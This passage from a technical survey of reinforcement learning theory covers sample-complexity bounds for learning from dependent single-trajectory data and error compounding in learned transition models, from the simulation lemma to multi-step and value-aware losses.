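The algorithm of Antos and colleagues is fitted policy iteration. Each round takes the greedy policy π for the previous fit and estimates its action-value function from the same path, which some fixed behaviour policy generated. The estimate should have a small Bellman residual f − T_πf. With a single sampled next state per row, however, the squared residual also contains the variance of the target, which biases the fit towards flat functions. They therefore chose f to minimise, and a second function h from the same class to maximise, a sampled version of

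‖f − T_πf‖² − ‖h − T_πf‖²

The same variance appears in both terms and cancels. With linear features, the solution is the same as that of least-squares policy iteration, so the theorem also covers that algorithm.

The proof needs a capacity measure for the functions Q(x, π(x)), where π is greedy for some other function Q′ in the class. Each one consists of pieces of Q, one per action, joined where the greedy action changes. The VC-crossing dimension of F is the VC dimension of the sets on which one member of F is at least as large as another. For d linear features it equals d, but it can be infinite for a class with a small pseudo-dimension. Antos and colleagues give an example made of increasing straight lines and a copy of each line with tiny ripples added. This class has pseudo-dimension at most 3, but for any n, comparing the lines with their copies picks out every subset of some n points.

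They assume that the path is stationary with β_m ≤ β·exp(−b·m^κ), and that the behaviour policy chooses every action with at least some fixed positive probability. This excludes the run-to-failure log, which contains no repairs. With κ = 1 and b small, the average loss in action value is then at most

2γ/(1−γ)² · [ √C · (E + (Λ²/(b·c·N))^(1/4)) + γ^(K/2)·Rmax ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the concentrability coefficient, and c is of order 1/Vmax⁴. E combines two approximation errors, each for the worst greedy policy: the smallest Bellman residual in the class, and the largest distance from the class to a backup of one of its members. Λ is roughly V·log N + log(K/δ). For M actions, V is 3M times the pseudo-dimension plus M(M−1) times the crossing dimension. Reusing the path in all K rounds costs only the logarithm of K.

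With two actions chosen by coin flip, five features, Rmax = 1, γ = 0.9, K = 50, δ = 0.05 and the mixing rate of the jump process, the theorem requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ steps to reduce the estimation error of a round to 1, on a scale where values reach 10. For data that mix almost at once, the same formula gives about 60,000 times fewer steps. Antos and colleagues regarded the N^(−1/4) rate as an artefact of the proof and expected N^(−1/2) to be possible with a larger constant in front of the approximation error.

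### Linear systems without mixing

Blocking treats slow mixing as a loss of information. For linear systems this is wrong, as Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) showed in *Learning Without Mixing*. Take a single number x that evolves as x_{t+1} = a·x_t + η_t, with independent normal noise η_t of variance σ². The least-squares estimate of a from T steps has the error

â − a = Σ x_t η_t / Σ x_t²

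Since η_t is independent of everything up to x_t, each term of the numerator has mean zero given the past. Such a sum is a martingale, and its typical size is σ·√(Σ x_t²), so the error is about σ/√(Σ x_t²). When |a| < 1 the states reach a variance of σ²/(1−a²), and the error is about √((1−a²)/T). The noise level cancels because larger noise also produces larger states. For T = 10,000:

| a | Mixing time 1/(1−a) | Error of least squares | Error if T shrinks by the mixing time |
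|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0044 | 0.0138 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0141 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0141 |

At a = 1 the process is a random walk, which never mixes, and the error is of order 1/T. When a > 1, the error falls exponentially, like a^(−T).

These gains apply to estimating a. The mean squared error in predicting the next state, over the states the system typically visits, is (â − a)²·σ²/(1−a²). This is about σ²/T for every stable a, so slow mixing neither helps nor hurts prediction.

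For a d-dimensional state with x_{t+1} = Ax_t + η_t, the sum Γ_k = Σ A^s(A^s)ᵀ over s < k measures how far k steps of noise push the state in each direction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in A, in operator norm, is at most a constant times

√( [d·log(d/δ) + log det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹)] / (T · λ_min(Γ_k)) )

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The block length k may take any value for which T/k exceeds a constant times the numerator. No eigenvalue of A may exceed 1 in absolute value, the learner must observe the whole state, and the system must really be linear.

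The proof needs only a lower bound on Σ x_t x_tᵀ. This is much easier to prove than closeness to the mean, because a sum of squares can be too small only if nearly all its terms are small. For any current state and any fixed direction, the noise makes the state's component in that direction exceed a certain size with probability at least 3/20, averaged over the next k steps. So the sum in that direction probably grows within each block of k steps, whatever happened before. A cover of the unit sphere extends the bound from one direction to all of them. The number of blocks, T/k, affects only the failure probability, and the rate still depends on the full T.

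The proof also bounds the ratio of the noise term to the sum of squares, because bounding the two separately would again weaken the guarantee for slowly mixing systems. For scaled rotations, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors unless the system is within about d/T of instability.

*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) studies systems in which the next state depends on the last p states. It defines learning without mixing as achieving a squared error of C·p·d²/(NT) from N trajectories of length T, where C is much smaller than the mixing time. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) also studies learning from many trajectories instead of one.

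### Nonlinear dynamics and the offset complexity

For a nonlinear system x_{i+1} = f*(x_i) + ε_i, Foster, Rakhlin and Sarkar (2020), in *Learning nonlinear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, start from the basic inequality of localisation, which also holds on dependent data. For the least-squares fit f̂ it reads

Σ ‖f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)‖² ≤ 2 Σ ⟨ε_i, f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)⟩

Doubling this inequality and moving one copy of the left side across bounds the average error on the visited states by the offset Rademacher complexity,

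E sup over g of (1/n) Σ [ 4⟨ε_i, g(x_i)⟩ − ‖g(x_i)‖² ]

where g runs over the differences f − f*. The negative term does the work of localisation, since it penalises functions far from f*. This step uses neither mixing nor stability. For the scalar linear system g(x) = θx, and the best θ gives 4(Σ ε_i x_i)²/(n·Σ x_i²), which is about 4σ²/n on average for any stable a.

We still have to bound the supremum for richer classes. This is harder than with independent data because the noise determines which states come later, whereas ordinary Rademacher complexity fixes the points before drawing the signs.

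### Sequential complexity

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari repaired the swap in *Online learning via sequential complexities* (2015). At each step, draw the next state and a copy of it from the same distribution, given the past. Swapping these two changes no probability at that step, but the later states now depend on which of the two the path kept. Since the signs record the swaps, the points form a binary tree. A tree x of depth n gives a point x_t(σ₁, ..., σ_{t−1}) for every sequence of earlier signs. The sequential Rademacher complexity is the largest value, over all trees, of

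E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_t f(x_t(σ₁, ..., σ_{t−1})) ]

However dependent the process is, the expected largest gap over f between the average of f(X_t) and the average of its conditional means given the past is at most twice this quantity.

A sequential cover at scale u is a set of trees of real numbers. For every f in F and every path of signs, some tree in the set must lie within u of f in root mean square along that path. Different paths may use different trees, so the cover need not reproduce f on all 2^n − 1 nodes at once. With N_seq(u) for the size of the smallest cover, on the worst tree, and functions between −1 and 1, Dudley's bound keeps its form:

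R_seq(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ from α to 1 of √(log N_seq(u)) du

Step functions, which are 1 for x ≥ t and 0 otherwise, have a small ordinary Rademacher complexity but a large sequential one. On 1,000 fixed points they produce at most 1,001 patterns, so by Massart's lemma their ordinary complexity is at most 0.12. For the sequential complexity, consider a tree that performs a binary search on [0, 1]. It starts at ½, then moves to the middle of the lower half after a plus sign and the middle of the upper half after a minus sign. For the signs +, −, +, the points are ½, ¼ and ⅜, and any threshold between ¼ and ⅜ gives the values 1, 0, 1. Some threshold always matches the signs in this way, so the supremum is the share of plus signs. This share averages ½, so the sequential complexity is at least ½ for every n.

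Actual processes can also behave this badly. Suppose a process starts with the interval from 0 to 1, and at each step the state is, with equal probability, the point one third or two thirds of the way along the current interval. The process then continues in the last third of the interval if the state was the lower point, and in the middle third if it was the upper point. Consider a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold in the final interval. At each step where the upper point came up, the function's value is 1 and its conditional mean given the earlier states is ½. At all other steps both are 0. The function's average along the path therefore exceeds the average of its conditional means by about ¼, however long the path is.

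Classes with finite covers in the sup norm do not have this problem. If two functions are within ε at every point, they are within ε along every path, so a sup-norm cover is also a sequential cover. Such classes include bounded Lipschitz functions on a cube, linear functions with bounded features and parameters, and the Bellman backups of these functions. The functions Q(x, π(x)) in policy iteration generally lack finite sup-norm covers because they jump where the greedy action changes, as step functions do at their thresholds. The mixing assumption of Antos and colleagues rules out processes for which those jumps would cause the problem.

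### From visited states to new ones

The offset bound applies only to the states on the observed path. It transfers to a fresh path only if the average of ‖f̂ − f*‖² over the visited states is not much smaller than its expected value.

Foster and colleagues derive this from stability. Suppose that, without noise, each step multiplies a weighted squared length xᵀKx by at most ρ < 1. If the noise has unit variance, then after on the order of d/(1−ρ)² steps, up to logarithmic factors, the sample covariance of the states is at least ¼ in every direction.

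The system x′ = relu(Θx) + noise, where relu replaces negative entries by zero, is stable if some positive diagonal matrix K satisfies ΘᵀKΘ ≤ ρK with ρ < 1. Small eigenvalues of Θ are not enough to guarantee stability. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has only zero eigenvalues, and applying it twice gives zero. But it sends (1, 0) to (1, −1), which relu turns back into (1, 0), so without noise the nonlinear system stays at (1, 0) forever.

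Least squares may be computationally intractable for such systems, so Foster and colleagues analyse a variant of gradient descent that omits the derivative of the nonlinearity. If the nonlinearity has slope at least ζ > 0 everywhere, the squared error in Θ is of order d²/n. For ReLU with normal noise the rate is the same, but the constant contains exp(8ρR), where R is at least d/(1−ρ). With d = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is at least e⁸⁰, which is more than 5 × 10³⁴. Foster and colleagues doubt that the exponential factor is necessary.

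Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, replace stability by two weaker conditions and cover general function classes. The dependency matrix has an entry for each pair of times i < j, which measures how much the path up to i can change the distribution of the path from j onwards. Its norm G is 1 for independent data and grows in proportion to T if the state never changes. The other condition, trajectory hypercontractivity, requires of the differences g = f − f* that

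average of ‖g‖⁴ ≤ C · (average of ‖g‖²)^α

with α above 1. It excludes functions that are almost always tiny but occasionally large, whose size a path could easily underestimate. If F contains f*, the noise has mean zero given the past and all differences are at most B, then for any radius r

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ 8M + r² + B² · N(r) · exp(−T·r^(4−2α) / (8CG²))

where N(r) is the size of a cover, at scale r/√8, of the differences whose root mean square is r. M is the offset complexity, and with noise of scale σ and one-dimensional outputs, a constant times

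γ² + σ²·log N(γ)/T + σδ + (σ/√T) · ∫ from δ to γ of √(log N(u)) du

bounds it for any γ ≥ δ ≥ 0, with covers in the largest-gap distance. This is the localised Dudley bound for independent data, with no trace of mixing. The dependence G appears only in the exponential term, which becomes negligible once T is large enough. If the class is merely bounded, α is 1 and G returns to the leading term.

Smoothness can guarantee the condition. Suppose the states are uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and let g have Lipschitz constant 1 and largest absolute value h ≤ 1. Then |g| is at least h/2 on an interval of length at least h/2, so the mean square of g is at least h³/8. Its mean fourth power is at most h² times its mean square, so the condition holds with C = 4 and α = 5/3.

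For the jump process, G² is about 19,700. With r² = T^(−2/3), the rate for Lipschitz functions on an interval, the exponential term becomes negligible only after roughly 10¹⁴ steps. Dependence therefore requires only a start-up sample, but a very large one, at least with these constants.

### When the class does not contain the target

The martingale arguments above need F to contain f*. Otherwise, part of the residual Y − f(X) depends on the state and does not average to zero given the past. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Nagaraj et al. (2020) for linear regression without this assumption. In the worst case, it needs more samples than it would with independent data, by a factor of the mixing time.

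*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows that much of the loss from blocking comes from Hoeffding-type inequalities. These use the range of a block sum, which for a block of k terms is k times the range of one term. The leading term of Bernstein's inequality instead uses the variance of the block sum, which is only k times the variance of one term if the terms are independent. For example, take a million independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, in blocks of 500, with a failure probability of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality on the blocks bounds the average by 0.055, and Bernstein's bounds it by 0.0035 + 0.002.

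Extending this to a whole class usually reintroduces the factor k. To prevent this, Ziemann and colleagues assume that functions close to f* in mean square are also small in a stronger norm, at most L·‖g‖^η for some η between 0 and 1. In the Lipschitz example above, h is at most 2‖g‖^(2/3), so η is 2/3. A version of chaining that tracks the variance and the range separately then moves the range term into the start-up sample. For stationary β-mixing data, and a class that is convex or contains the true regression function, the squared error for d parameters is of order

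V · (d + log(1/δ)) / n

V is the variance of the noise after summing over the path, so it includes correlations over time. If the class contains the regression function and the noise has mean zero given the past, V is the variance of a single noise term. If the residual depends only on the state of the jump process, V is 99 times as large, the factor found above for any average. Dependence therefore affects the leading term only to the extent that the residuals are correlated. The theorem requires mixing, so it does not cover the random walk. Ziemann and colleagues left a unified treatment open.

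| Result | Conditions on the path | Conditions on the model | Cost of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, Antos and colleagues | stationary, exponential β-mixing | finite VC-crossing dimension | sample size divided by 2k |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | no eigenvalue above 1, noise in all directions | linear, exactly correct | none in the rate |
| Foster and colleagues | stable with a quadratic certificate | generalised linear, correct | start-up sample and constants |
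| Ziemann and Tu | G² grows more slowly than T | contains f*, hypercontractive | start-up sample |
| Ziemann and colleagues | stationary, β-mixing | convex or contains the regression function, norm condition | start-up sample and correlated residuals |

### One round of fitted iteration on a path

In fitted Q-iteration, the previous fit g supplies the regression targets. If g were fixed in advance, the difference between a row's target and Tg(s, a) would have mean zero given the past, by the Markov property. The regression would then satisfy the noise condition of Ziemann and Tu whenever F contains Tg, so Bellman completeness would also remove the mixing time from the leading term for data from a single path. If the inherent Bellman error is positive, the residuals can be correlated over time, and their long-run variance replaces V.

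But g comes from the same path, so it depends on states after the row in question and the martingale property fails. A bound uniform over g solves this, as it does for reused independent samples.

Ziemann and colleagues' 1/n rate for β-mixing data suggests that the doubled exponents in Lee and Ryu's single-trajectory bounds come from the proof rather than from dependence in the data, at least for classes that meet the norm condition. Haußmann and colleagues' faster rate for fitted Q-iteration assumes independent rows, so it does not yet apply to a single trajectory.

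## Learned transition models and multi-step prediction, 2002–2026

A transition model needs only one fit because its targets are next states that the agent observed, whereas the targets in fitted iteration change from one iteration to the next. The model's errors degrade the agent's decisions later, when the agent uses the model to plan.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma of 2002 converts one-step model error into value error. Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the learned ones, with known rewards between 0 and Rmax. Fix a policy π, and let V be its value function in the environment and V̂ its value function in the model. If PV stands for the expected value at the next state under π, then V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

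V̂ − V = γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γP(V̂ − V)

The last term is the same difference one step later, so we can substitute the equation into itself again and again:

V̂ − V = γ · Σ γ^t P^t (P̂ − P)V̂, with t running from 0 to infinity

Each step of the real trajectory adds the model's error about the next value at that point. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is at most ε for every state and action, then (P̂ − P)V̂ is at most ε·Vmax in absolute value, because V̂ lies between 0 and Vmax. Hence

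|V̂ − V| ≤ γ·ε·Vmax/(1−γ) = γ·ε·Rmax/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of steps at which the model errs, and the other from the range of the value function. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this dependence quadratic in the horizon. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps Vmax as a separate factor and calls the dependence linear.

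The bound is loose for the three-state machine. The model estimated from ten trial runs is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the truth and gives the good machine a value of 1.667 instead of 1.6. The bound allows an error of 0.2, but the actual error is 0.067, which the formula reproduces exactly. The model's error in the expected next value is 0.1 × (1.667 − 0.833) = 0.083, and the discounted number of visits to the good state is 1.6. Multiplying these by the discount factor gives 0.5 × 0.083 × 1.6 = 0.067. At γ = 0.99 the bound's multiplier is 9,900, so a distance of 0.01 allows a value error of 99, although no value can exceed 100.

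The policy that is best in the model has at least as high a value there as the truly optimal policy. Its loss is therefore at most the sum of the errors in the model's values for these two policies, or 2γεRmax/(1−γ)². The bound for fitted value iteration has the same power of 1/(1−γ), but its ε is an error in values, which grow with Vmax. When that error is measured as a fraction of Vmax, the bound for planning in a model is smaller by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

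The sum behind the lemma depends only on the model's average error over the states that π visits in the real environment, so a concentrability coefficient can again connect it to the data. Luo and colleagues also give a version that measures how far π departs from the policy that collected the data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. This adds 2√2·Rmax·√(KL)/(1−γ)² to the bound. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, this term alone exceeds 100 once the divergence passes 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ in some state. Algorithms that follow this analysis keep simulated trajectories short, often under ten steps.

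### Maximum likelihood and bracketing numbers

The usual way to make the total variation distance small is maximum likelihood, which picks the model in a class 𝒫 that gives the observed next states the highest probability. The appendix of *FLAMBE* (2020) proves a guarantee for this method by bounding the squared Hellinger distance H², the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes, which is at least as large as the squared total variation distance.

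For independent samples and a finite class that contains the true model, the proof is short:

1. For a model P′ in 𝒫, let Z be the product over the n samples of √(P′/P), evaluated at the observed next states.
2. The expected value of one factor is 1 − H²/2, averaged over states and actions. If h² is the average of H², the expected value of Z is at most exp(−nh²/2).
3. By Markov's inequality and the union bound, Z is below exp(−nh²/2)·|𝒫|/δ for every model at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.
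4. The maximum-likelihood model fits the sample at least as well as the true one, so its Z is at least 1. Hence h² ≤ 2·log(|𝒫|/δ)/n.

The squared error falls as 1/n without a separate localisation argument, because the expected value of Z shrinks exponentially with the distance from the truth. The proof needs no range bound either. *FLAMBE* extends the result to samples that depend on earlier ones, so the result also holds for a single trajectory without a mixing condition.

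An ordinary cover does not extend this argument to an infinite class, because a model's neighbour in the cover may give probability zero to a next state that occurred. The neighbour's product is then zero, however well the model fits. Brackets avoid this problem. A bracket [l, u] is the set of all functions that lie between l and u everywhere. It is an ε-bracket if l and u are at most ε apart, and the bracketing number N_[](ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that cover the class. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) applies the proof to the upper ends u, whose products are at least as large as the products of the models below them.

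With finitely many states, take brackets of width 1/(n|S|) in the largest-gap distance. The probabilities in u then sum to at most 1 + 1/n, which raises the expected product by a factor of at most √e. The distance between u and the model adds another term of order 1/n, and the result is

h² ≤ 4·[log(N_[]/δ) + 1]/n

*Optimistic MLE* (2022) notes that the bracketing number is in general at least as large as the covering number. The two are equal up to a factor of 2 in the scale when distance is the largest gap between two functions (the sup norm), because f − ε and f + ε bracket every function within ε of f. The bracketing number can be much larger when distance is an average gap.

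Combining this with the simulation lemma gives an end-to-end bound. If C is the concentrability coefficient for discounted visits to state-action pairs, the best policy in the fitted model loses at most

4γRmax/(1−γ)² · √( C·[log(N_[]/δ) + 1]/n )

The bound covers every value function at once, so it still holds when the agent plans with the same data used to fit the model. The three-state machine has 18 transition probabilities, so N_[] ≤ (3n)^18. With uniform data, C is at most 6, and the bound requires about 12 million transitions to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with δ = 0.05.

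The model-based bound on the number of samples grows as C/((1−γ)⁴ε²), whereas Munos and Szepesvári's bound for fitted value iteration grows as C³/((1−γ)¹⁸ε⁶). Part of this difference comes from the sharper proof. The model-based bound also assumes that 𝒫 contains the true dynamics, and a class of transition models usually has more entropy than a class of value functions. For a finite table, the entropy grows with |S|²|A| instead of |S||A|.

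Using brackets at a single scale leaves a logarithm of n in the bound, which chaining can remove. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates a guarantee from van de Geer (2000) that uses Dudley's entropy integral with brackets in place of covers. The integral includes only models within Hellinger distance ε of the truth. Each model is first averaged with the true one, so that the average gives every observed next state at least half its true probability. If the bracketing entropy at scale u is of order u^(−p) with p < 2, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true models is of order n^(−2/(2+p)), the same rate that localisation gives for least squares.

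### Bounds that hardly depend on the horizon

Suppose an episode lasts H steps and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. If maximum likelihood selects a model from a finite class 𝒫 using K recorded episodes, the squared Hellinger errors over all KH transitions sum to at most a constant multiple of log|𝒫|. The squared errors along an average episode therefore sum to about log|𝒫|/K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the H unsquared errors sum to at most about √(H·log|𝒫|/K), so the bound from the simulation lemma still grows with √H.

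Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, remove this factor. If the value function hardly varies over the possible next states, then wrong probabilities hardly change its average. For two distributions f and g on [0, 1] they use

|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ 4·√(variance of f · D) + 5D

where D is within a constant factor of the squared Hellinger distance. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the products gives the square root of the summed variances times the summed D. The variances of the next value along an episode sum to the variance of the total reward, which is at most ¼ for any H. The lemma needs the variance of the model's value function instead of the true one, and most of the proof goes into bounding successive moments of their difference.

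For recorded data the algorithm keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss relative to any policy π* is at most a constant times

√( C·Var·log(|𝒫|/δ)/K ) + C·log(|𝒫|/δ)/K

Var is the variance of the total reward under π*, and C measures the models' errors along π* relative to their errors on the data. If the environment and π* are deterministic, Var is zero and the loss falls as 1/K.

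For infinite classes, the bound gains a logarithmic dependence on the horizon because the brackets must have width 1/(KH|S|). The effect is small. With K = 1,000 and three states, raising H from 10 to 10,000 raises log(KH|S|) from 10.3 to 17.2. Wang and colleagues conjecture that chaining would remove this dependence. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently, since it has to plan over a whole set of models. The bound also depends on how rewards are normalised. If every step can give a reward of 1, the loss scales up by H.

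### Smooth dynamics and Wasserstein distance

Total variation is too strict for many continuous systems. If a ball lands at 1.00 m and the model predicts 1.01 m, the two outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the ball example, it is 0.01 m.

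Suppose the model's one-step predictions are within Δ of the truth in this distance, from every state and for every action. Suppose also that one step of the model increases the distance between two state distributions by at most a factor K. Let δ_n be the distance between the model's n-step prediction and the truth for the same actions. To bound it, apply the model once to the true distribution after n − 1 steps. The result is within K·δ_{n−1} of the model's own n-step prediction and within Δ of the truth. Therefore δ_n ≤ Δ + K·δ_{n−1}, and

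δ_n ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + ... + K^(n−1))

One could instead apply the true dynamics to the model's distribution, so K can be taken as the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants. If rewards have Lipschitz constant K_R and γK < 1, discounting and summing these errors gives a value error of at most γK_RΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)). At γ = 0.99, the multiplier of K_RΔ is 9,900 for K = 1 and about 19,600 for K = 1.005. There is no bound once K reaches 1.0102.

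Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is attained when the dynamics and the reward are linear. In other cases it can be far too large. In their grid world, an obstacle can leave two neighbouring positions two cells apart after one step, so K is 2. After 20 steps the bound is about a million times the one-step error, although the grid is only a few cells wide.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) obtains growth linear in H for a neural network that predicts the change in state from normalised features. Normalisation limits the length of the features, so each step moves the predicted state by at most a fixed amount. This bound prevents explosive growth but does not depend on the training error, so more data do not make it smaller.

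### Covers of composed models

The bounds above apply to a model fitted to one-step predictions, whose error can grow when the model is applied repeatedly. Training on h-step predictions instead requires a bound on the gap between sample averages and true means across the class of h-step functions. The size of that class depends on how one-step models compose.

Let f and g be one-step models with Lipschitz constant L that differ by at most ε at every point. After h steps their predictions differ by at most

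ε + Lε + ... + L^(h−1)ε = ε·(L^h − 1)/(L − 1)

by the same recursion as before, whatever the actions. An ε-cover of the one-step class is therefore a cover of the h-step class at this larger scale. To cover the h-step class at scale η, the one-step cover needs scale η(L − 1)/(L^h − 1).

For L = 1.2 and h = 20, L^h is 38.3 and the amplification factor is 187. A p-parameter class with entropy p·log(1/ε) gains p·log 187 = 5.2p, of which p·h·log L = 3.6p depends on h. At η = 0.01 the entropy rises from 4.6p to 9.8p, about double. If the entropy is ε^(−d), it is multiplied by 187^d:

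| Entropy of the one-step class | Effect of 20 steps at L = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| p·log(1/ε) | adds 5.2p |
| ε^(−1) | 187 times as large |
| ε^(−2) | 35,000 times |
| ε^(−3) | 6.5 million times |
| ε^(−10) | 5 × 10²² times |

Covering all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 38.3, the largest the composed models can reach, would avoid only part of this growth. That constant is about 32 times the one-step models' 1.2, so the entropy would still be about 32^d times as large.

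For parametric classes, training directly on 20-step outcomes can require more data than iterating a one-step fit, because noise accumulates over the 20 steps. In the system x′ = 1.2x + noise, iterating a one-step fit for 20 steps multiplies its error by up to 187. If the error falls as 1/√n, the iterated fit needs about 35,000 times as much data to be as accurate over 20 steps as over one. The noise accumulated over 20 steps has 3,338 times the variance of the noise in one step. If each stretch of 20 transitions counts as one sample, the direct fit needs 3,338 × 20, or about 67,000, times as many transitions to reach that accuracy.

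### Predicting several steps at once

In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train H separate functions, where the h-th maps a state and a sequence of h actions directly to the state h steps later. Every state in a simulated trajectory is predicted from the real first state and the actions chosen so far. The policy chooses each action from the latest predicted state, but the model never takes predicted states as inputs.

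When the dynamics are deterministic and the reward has Lipschitz constant K_R, the error in an H-step value function computed with a one-step model is at most K_R times the sum over h of (H − h) times the one-step error at step h. The factor H − h appears because an early error affects all later rewards. With a multi-step model, the bound is K_R times the sum of the h-step errors, without that factor.

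To compare the h-step errors they use Rademacher complexity, and for their network class it grows with h only through the coding of the actions. The two bounds are then

| Model | Bound on the value error | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | H(H−1)/2 · (C₁ + C₂) | 190·C₁ + 190·C₂ |
| Multi-step | (H−1)·C₁ + H(H−1)/2 · C₂ | 19·C₁ + 190·C₂ |

C₁ contains the training error and the complexity due to the state, and C₂ contains the complexity due to the actions. Asadi and colleagues expect C₁ to be larger than C₂, in which case the multi-step bound is up to ten times smaller.

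The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the weights H − h add up errors without amplifying them, which is wrong for expanding dynamics. Suppose the truth is x′ = 1.2x, the process starts at x = 0, the reward is x, and the model predicts 1.2x + Δ. The 20-step value is then off by 833Δ, but the one-step bound is only 190Δ. Second, the comparison favours the multi-step model because C₁ contains the same training error for every h, as though a network of fixed size fitted 20-step dynamics as easily as one-step dynamics. With L = 1.2, the 20-step function can be 32 times as steep as the one-step function, and Luo and colleagues warn that multi-step predictions may have larger errors for this reason.

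In experiments on Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, three small control tasks, the multi-step model with H = 8 performed as well as or better than the one-step model over 100 runs. Multi-step prediction has also worked in larger models. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates many future states and rewards together, and reports a 44% improvement over one-step models on the locomotion tasks of D4RL, a collection of recorded data sets.

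### Losses that match the value function

Model error enters the simulation lemma only through (P̂ − P)V̂. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski's value-aware loss of 2017 therefore measures a model by the largest value of |(P̂ − P)V| over a class 𝒱 of value functions. If 𝒱 contains every function between 0 and Vmax, the loss is Vmax times the total variation distance. If 𝒱 contains all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, the loss is the Wasserstein distance. With a smaller class, the loss ignores more model errors. Suppose the machine's state also records the colour of a lamp that affects nothing. A model whose only error is always getting the colour wrong has total variation error 1, but no value-aware error if every function in 𝒱 ignores the lamp.

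Covering numbers give a guarantee for a fit of this kind. Choose the model P′ that minimises, over all value functions V in 𝒱 and weights w in a class 𝒲, the largest value of

| (1/n) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) · [V(s′ᵢ) − (P′V)(sᵢ, aᵢ)] |

The weights, at most C, turn the data distribution into the one a policy visits. For the true model every such average has mean zero, so a single next state per row suffices. *FLAMBE* describes a similar adversarial objective as an alternative to maximum likelihood. One cover of the whole family of averages bounds the error in a policy's value by a constant times

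γ/(1−γ) · C·Vmax · √( [log N(𝒫) + log N(𝒱) + log N(𝒲)] / n )

with a term log(1/δ) added inside the brackets, and covers at a scale of about 1/√n. The entropy of the value functions is now part of the price, and 𝒱 must contain the policy's value function in every candidate model.

### Why compounding looks worse in practice

Model-based methods are known in practice for compounding errors, although in theory their horizon dependence is at least as good as that of model-free methods. Jiang suggests that the mismatch comes from how the one-step error is measured. Most deep-learning systems predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the observed one, rather than fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood. A small squared distance does not imply a small total variation distance, so the simulation lemma doesn't apply. In Talvitie's 2017 experiments, models of raw pixels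 generated configurations that the real system could never produce.

Squared error is justified when the policy's value function in the learned model is smooth. If that function has Lipschitz constant L, predicting a next state at distance e from the true one changes the value by at most L·e. In linear control with Gaussian noise, minimising squared error is also equivalent to maximum likelihood, which may be why models work well there in both theory and practice.

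Another popular loss ignores states and scores only the rewards that the model predicts along a recorded sequence of actions. It takes its name from MuZero, a 2020 program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning in a learned model. Jiang shows that the true model need not minimise this loss in a random environment. Suppose the true first step leads to state A or state C with probability ½ each. Action L pays 1 in A and 0 in C, and action R pays the reverse. A wrong model always goes to a state B, where both actions pay ½. With random actions:

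| Model | Expected reward loss | Value of choosing L in A and R in C |
|---|---|---|
| True model | ½ | 1 |
| Wrong model | ¼ | ½ |

The true model samples its own A or C independently of the one that occurred, so its loss includes the randomness of both samples. The wrong model predicts the average, so its loss includes only the randomness of the actual outcome.

The loss can require exponentially many samples in a deterministic environment. Suppose the true process is a chain in which actions do not affect the next state, and only the last of H actions earns a reward, 1 for L and 0 for R. A wrong model has states that record all past actions, and it predicts the same rewards except for a reward of 100 when every action is R. A random policy produces that sequence with probability 2^(−H). For H = 20, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 episodes is below 1%. Maximum likelihood can reject the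 wrong model after a single R, because the model predicts the wrong next state.

The data in this example cover the states visited in the true environment well, but not those visited in the wrong model. Jiang points out that the simulation lemma also holds with the states visited in the learned model and the value function of the true environment. Requiring the data to cover the states visited in the learned model would rule out the example.

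### Bounds for learned world models

The term "world model" now usually means a large network that predicts future observations or an internal encoding of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error as a central obstacle, especially where objects make contact and small differences in state have abrupt effects. The theory mostly reuses the recursion for Lipschitz models. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds that one-step transition error can add a term proportional to H² to the return error, and reward error a term proportional to H. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses the same recursion to weight predictions at different horizons, and notes that its constants are conditional bounds, not measured properties of its models.

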